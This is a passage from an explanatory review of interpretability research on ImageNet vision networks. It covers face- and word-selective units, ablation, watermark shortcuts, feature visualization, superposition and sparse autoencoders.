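A newer experiment tested face recognition itself, which ImageNet's classes cannot measure. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), researchers suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision part of Topo-Omni, a model in which similar units lie close together, and this selectively harmed face recognition. Artificially activating the face units biased the model towards perceiving a face, whatever the picture showed. Topo-Omni learned from more than pictures alone, so these results are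 weaker evidence about whether face units arise without labels than about what such units do.

### Word units and insects

When Prince and colleagues removed the word-selective units, the worst-hit classes included insects, "padlock", "wallet" and "dust jacket" (another name for ImageNet's "book jacket" class). Writing in the images could explain the effect on dust jackets, and on padlocks and wallets, which often have a brand name on them, but not the effect on insects.

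Prince and colleagues offer two explanations. ImageNet may contain too little lettering for the network to form units devoted to it, so the units that respond best to words mostly serve other purposes. Or responses to letters may develop from features of thin-lined objects such as insects. They note that a word-selective region in the human brain also responds more to insects than to objects such as chairs or cars.

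"Word detector" is probably too strong a name for these units as a group. In the localizer test, they responded more to words than to faces, bodies, scenes, scrambled pictures and objects, but the only objects were cars and guitars. A unit that responds to thin dark strokes could easily pass this test, and it would also respond to insect legs and antennae. Adding insects, bare twigs and wire to the localizer would show how many of the units still respond most to words. Some might, since the group could contain a few real text units alongside many stroke units, and the researchers removed them all together.

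The face units raise a similar problem with dogs, but that overlap is easier to explain because dogs have faces. The insect result makes it less clear how the word units relate to words.

### Watermarks on cartons

Better evidence that ImageNet networks use writing of some kind comes from changing the pictures rather than removing units. Many of the "carton" photographs in the training set have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none in the validation set do. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) added a translucent Chinese watermark to every validation picture. A standard 50-layer network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

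The network probably responds to the watermark as a visual texture more than as text in general. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) compares several scripts in the same network. Korean raised carton accuracy by 34 points, simple Chinese numerals by 22, and English by 4 or 8. With 50 cartons in the validation set, 4 points is only two pictures. The effect was strongest for dense characters that look like those in the training photographs.

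Bykov and colleagues came closer to ablating the units responsible. They ranked the features just before the output of DenseNet-161, one of their 20 ImageNet networks, by sensitivity to Chinese characters. They then left out the most sensitive features and trained a new last layer to recognize the 256 classes of another photograph collection. Leaving out 0.5% of the features made the new classifier much less sensitive to the characters, so a small group of units carried much of the watermark signal. Leaving out as many as 10% did not significantly reduce the classifier's accuracy, but this doesn't show that the original network could do without the signal, because the signal was of little use in the new task.

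### Compensation and unfamiliar activations

A small loss after an ablation is hard to interpret, because other units may carry the same information. If a researcher removes one of a network's four face channels, the remaining three may be enough. How far a network spreads information depends partly on its training. In their 2018 study, Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of AlexNet with a random half of the conv5 channels switched off at each training step. Removing any one conv5 channel from this network did much less damage to the worst-hit class, because the information was spread across many channels.

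A large loss can also be misleading, because some of the damage may come from giving the later layers a combination of activations they didn't encounter in training, and not from the missing information. When a face is in view, the intact network never has all its face units inactive while everything else responds normally. Setting a single unit to zero at least gives it a common value in these networks, since every negative total becomes zero. Morcos and colleagues compared this with holding each channel at its average activation, and the average did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks. Retraining the later layers, as Bykov and colleagues did, reduces the problem, but the test then measures what a network could do without the units instead of how the original network used them.

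Ablation also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested this in *Selectivity considered harmful* by penalizing class selectivity during training. Their review, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), reports that networks do not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. A later study, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), found that class selectivity does matter during the first passes through the training data. The penalty applied to selectivity for the labelled classes, so it is still unknown whether a network could do equally well without face units.

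## How selectively the units respond

Yosinski and colleagues named their face and text detectors after the things that activated them, but such names can mislead. For example, the nine training images that most activate channel 2 of conv5 show dogs, but the channel also responded to the flowers on a blanket in view of the webcam, and its synthetic images contain traces of flowers.

The nine photographs that activate a channel most, out of 1.3 million, can hide other things it responds to. Suppose a channel's activation reaches 100 for the best dog faces and 90 for the best flowers. Dogs will then fill all nine places, even if thousands of flowers activate the channel strongly. ImageNet also has about a hundred classes of dogs, so dogs have many chances to produce an extreme value. Gorton (2024) avoids this problem in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* by dividing the range from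 zero to the highest activation into ten equal bands and looking at random images from each band.

### A unit for monarch butterflies

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) recorded the full range of activations across the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. They analysed 233 of the 256 conv5 channels and more than half of the units in fc6 and fc7.

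Their main example is unit 1199 of fc6. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show monarch butterflies. That is a precision of 98%, well above the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required. But the set contains 1,241 monarchs, so those 59 give a recall of only 5%. The other monarchs are spread over the unit's whole range of activations. They average 39, against a maximum of 95, and 72 of them don't activate the unit at all.

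A lower threshold would catch more monarchs but also admit more of everything else. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used a measure called informedness:

informedness = recall − false-alarm rate

Here the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that exceed the threshold. The best value for unit 1199 was 0.82, which a threshold would achieve if 92% of the monarch photographs and 10% of the others exceeded it. But because there are about 720,000 other photographs, that threshold would produce about 72,000 false alarms and at most 1,241 hits, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the images above it would show a monarch.

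None of the hidden units analysed could pick out a class reliably. The most precise unit, in fc7, responded more strongly to only 8% of the monarch butterfly photographs than to every photograph of anything else.

In the same study, the number of units that counted as selective depended heavily on the measure. On the class selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues used, 1,487 of the fc7 units scored above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Unit 0 of fc7 scored 0.813 on the index for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among its top images was "orangutan", at 14%. The index can be high for a unit that outputs zero for most photographs, because its average over the other classes is then tiny and even a modest average for one class is large by comparison.

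### Weak cues and unlabelled concepts

Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers, but they call how selective a unit must be to count as a detector "a terminological point". Yosinski and colleagues' explanation requires only that the units provide useful partial information, which a graded cue can do.

At the threshold in the example, a photograph of a monarch is about nine times as likely to activate unit 1199 as a photograph of something else. The odds that a random photograph shows a monarch are about 1 to 580. Three independent cues of this strength would multiply those odds by nearly 800, making a monarch more likely than not. Real cues overlap, so a network would need more than three, but each fc7 unit receives input from all 4,096 units in fc6.

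Such a cue can look weak. In GoogLeNet, another network trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest Network Dissection score for buses in its layer had no buses among the 100 images that activated it most. On average, buses still activated it about three times as strongly as other images did.

A more serious difficulty in applying the study to faces and text is that Gale and colleagues scored units against ImageNet's classes, so they did not test face channels on faces or text channels on text. Even a perfect face detector would be scored as a bridegroom detector, with an informedness of about 0.80. About 99% of the photographs above its threshold would count as false alarms, because they show faces but not bridegrooms. It would therefore look about as poor as the monarch unit.

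A fair test of channel 151 would measure its precision and recall on photographs with marked faces, such as the ImageNet photographs annotated by Yang and colleagues. Testing a text channel would require photographs with marked lettering, including plenty of small and partly hidden print, so that a channel that detects only large headlines would score low on recall.

### How far to trust synthesized images

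Synthesized images can reveal a preference that isn't apparent from the top photographs, as they did for channel 2, but a person has to recognize what they show. Gale and colleagues used a newer form of activation maximization, in which a second network generates realistic pictures, to make 100 images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units. Five or six people looked at each set and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common.

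At least 80% of the viewers said yes for 4.3% of the conv5 units, or about 11 of the 256. For the output units, which were trained to recognize particular classes, the figure was 59.3%. Viewers were told to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. Some might also have said no to a set of faces or letters, since neither is clearly an object, animal or place. The 4.3% therefore probably underestimates the share of units with a recognizable preference.

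A recognizable image also doesn't show that a unit responds only to what the image depicts. In an example from the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, an image synthesized for the "hartebeest" output is likely to activate the "impala" output strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, raise a deeper doubt, which is whether a network processes synthesized images in the same way as photographs. They altered networks so that the synthesized images showed arbitrary pictures, while responses to photographs hardly changed. They then tested an ordinary InceptionV1, which is another name for GoogLeNet:

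1. Synthesize an image for a class output, such as a cat class.
2. Run it through the network, along with photographs of that class and of other classes.
3. In each layer, measure how similar the pattern of activations for the synthesized image is to the pattern for photographs of its own class.
4. Put the result on a scale where 1 is the usual similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

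The result was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, which means that a synthesized cat's activations were no closer to a photographed cat's than those of a photograph from a different class. Similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a synthesized image can have odd colours and edges and still contain the right parts. But the mismatch is harder to dismiss in the layers that other researchers describe as responding to parts of objects, and it extended into those too.

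The test covered output units, so it doesn't directly measure how well the synthetic faces for channel 151 reflect that channel's normal behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues also proved more generally that if someone knows only a unit's highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them, no method can guarantee a better prediction of its activation on other images than always guessing the midpoint between the two. Real units may be more predictable than this worst case, but the result explains why a picture of a unit's maximum can't replace measurements over its whole range.

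They recommend using synthesized images to explore a network rather than to confirm an idea about it, and always combining them with real examples. Webcam video and photographs already provide some of this support for channel 151, but the text channels have none.

### Several forms or several meanings

A unit that responds to things that look different may still represent a single concept. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call such a unit multifaceted. Their example is the output unit for "grocery store", which has to respond to both rows of produce and a shop front seen from the car park. They also count the face detector that responds to people and lions as multifaceted.

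Their method makes a separate synthetic image for each form a unit responds to. For a hidden unit, it takes the 1,000 images or patches from 50,000 validation photographs that activate the unit most, and groups them by how similarly the network represents them. It then averages the 15 images nearest the centre of each group and starts activation maximization from that average instead of from noise. For the "bell pepper" output, the method produced separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers. They found that units in higher layers were more multifaceted than units in lower ones.

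A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images synthesized to activate the unit show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as distinct patterns, which is evidence against a possibility the paper considers, that the unit responds to some subtle property shared by cat faces and cars.

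It can be hard to tell which kind a unit is from its responses alone, but the connections between units can help. In the same network, Olah and colleagues traced separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. These pathways later join in units that respond to both, which is good evidence that those units represent dog heads in general.

Channel 151 is probably multifaceted, because human, cat and lion faces have a similar arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth. Channel 2 is less clear, because it might respond to dog faces and flowers as two unrelated things, or to dark spots surrounded by something lighter, which both can have. The same question arises for Prince and colleagues' word units, which also help to recognize insects.

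### Three features in two units

Polysemantic units might exist because they let a network represent more things than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in very small networks. It uses "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as the presence of a face. The network represents each feature as a direction, which is a particular combination of activations across units. Superposition occurs when the network stores more features than it has units, so their directions must overlap.

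Suppose that two units, A and B, have to represent three equally common features, say faces, flowers and wheels. The best arrangement puts the three directions 120 degrees apart:

- face: (0.87, 0.5)
- flower: (−0.87, 0.5)
- wheel: (0, −1)

A later layer computes how much face is present by multiplying A by 0.87 and B by 0.5, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. It computes the other features the same way, each with its own pair of numbers.

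| In the picture | A | B | Face reading | Flower reading | Wheel reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flower | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Face and flower | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, every reading is correct. The absent features each get a total of −0.5, which becomes zero. When a face and a flower appear together, each reading falls to half its correct value. Such errors are rare if each feature appears independently in 1% of pictures, because only about 1% of the pictures with any feature then contain more than one.

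Unit B outputs 0.5 for both faces and flowers, so it is polysemantic. Its output alone cannot distinguish the two, but the pair of units distinguishes them perfectly. A direction is therefore a better candidate than a unit for "the face feature". Looking for directions doesn't rule out a dedicated face unit, because a single unit is also a direction, one that ignores all the other units.

The example simplifies a lot. Its units can have negative activations, unlike AlexNet's conv5 channels, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. But Olah and colleagues found something similar in InceptionV1, where one layer has a unit for cars and the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. They suggest that this saves units and works as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

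There are also reasons to keep studying individual units. A network applies its cut-off at zero to each unit separately, which can encourage features to line up with units. Zhou and colleagues' ablations support this: removing real units hurt the worst-hit classes more than removing random combinations did. Also, a network does not necessarily use a direction that separates faces from other things. For example, Xu and colleagues' classifier could pick out faces from the activations of a network trained without any faces.

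### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they represent. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Let v be the list of activations at one position in a layer. In conv5 this would be 256 numbers, one from each channel. The autoencoder calculates

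f = ReLU(E(v − b)) and v′ = Df + b

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f says how strongly each learned feature is present, and each column of D is that feature's direction. E, D and b are numbers that the autoencoder learns by minimizing

‖v − v′‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding v, and the second penalizes the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ makes the activations sparser. Some versions instead keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero.

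Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1, using ImageNet photographs. One unit in those layers responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into a feature for each orientation, but left a third that responded to both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the mixed feature weakened and the other two grew stronger. How the autoencoder divides a unit into features therefore depends partly on its settings. Gorton presents these results as early examples, and they concern curves, not faces or text.

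In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) applied k-sparse autoencoders to the middle layers of the same network. The autoencoders had 16 times as many features as the network had units, with 32 features active at a time. In one layer, one feature responded to animals facing left and another to animals facing right. Both fed into a feature in the next layer that responded to animal faces. To find such links, Bozoukov removed the activations most closely related to a feature and looked for the largest change in the next layer.

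This is the closest of these results to channel 151, but the evidence is limited. Bozoukov describes the later feature as an animal-face detector in one place and as a detector of animals near the bottom of the picture in another. The study gives examples rather than a full survey, and none is a feature for human faces or text.

### Measuring whether a feature has one meaning

A feature is monosemantic if it responds to only one kind of thing. Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of features, so researchers want to score monosemanticity automatically. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a score that averages the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images strongly activate the feature. A separate image network measures the similarity. A feature that responded only to close-up pictures of koalas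 scored about 0.9.

The researchers tested the score by showing people the top 16 images for each of two features and asking which set was more focused on one thing. People agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two scores were nearly equal and 94% when they were far apart.

In CLIP, a network trained on images together with text, the best original unit in each layer tested scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder features scored up to 1.00. The gap probably exaggerates the improvement. The score rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest becomes zero. If a unit has both positive and negative activations, most images then get a middling weight, and the unit's score is close to the average similarity of unrelated pictures, even if its top images are all koalas. An autoencoder feature is zero for most images, so those images drop out of the average.

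The autoencoder also reconstructed CLIP's activations less accurately when fewer features were active. It accounted for 66.8% of the variation in the activations with at most 20 features active, and 31.3% with one. The part it fails to reconstruct could contain information about faces or text.

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) objects that the score depends on the network used to measure similarity. Some networks give nearly all images similar codes, so even unrelated images are rated as similar. The paper proposes a measure based on the feature's own activations instead.

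Another approach counts how many of the images that most strongly activate a feature share a class. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this measure for a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and finds that features score higher if the autoencoder gives more weight to rebuilding activations that already have one meaning. The measure has the same weakness as precision in Gale and colleagues' study, since it leaves out all the images that activate the feature less strongly.

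Both kinds of score work better for features that detect a single class, such as koalas, than for features that detect faces or text. A feature that responded to all text and nothing else would probably score low on both, because it would respond to book jackets, delivery vans and scoreboards, which belong to different classes and don't look alike as whole pictures. Comparing only the patches that activate the feature would be fairer, and testing it on pictures with the lettering removed could show whether its response depends on the text.
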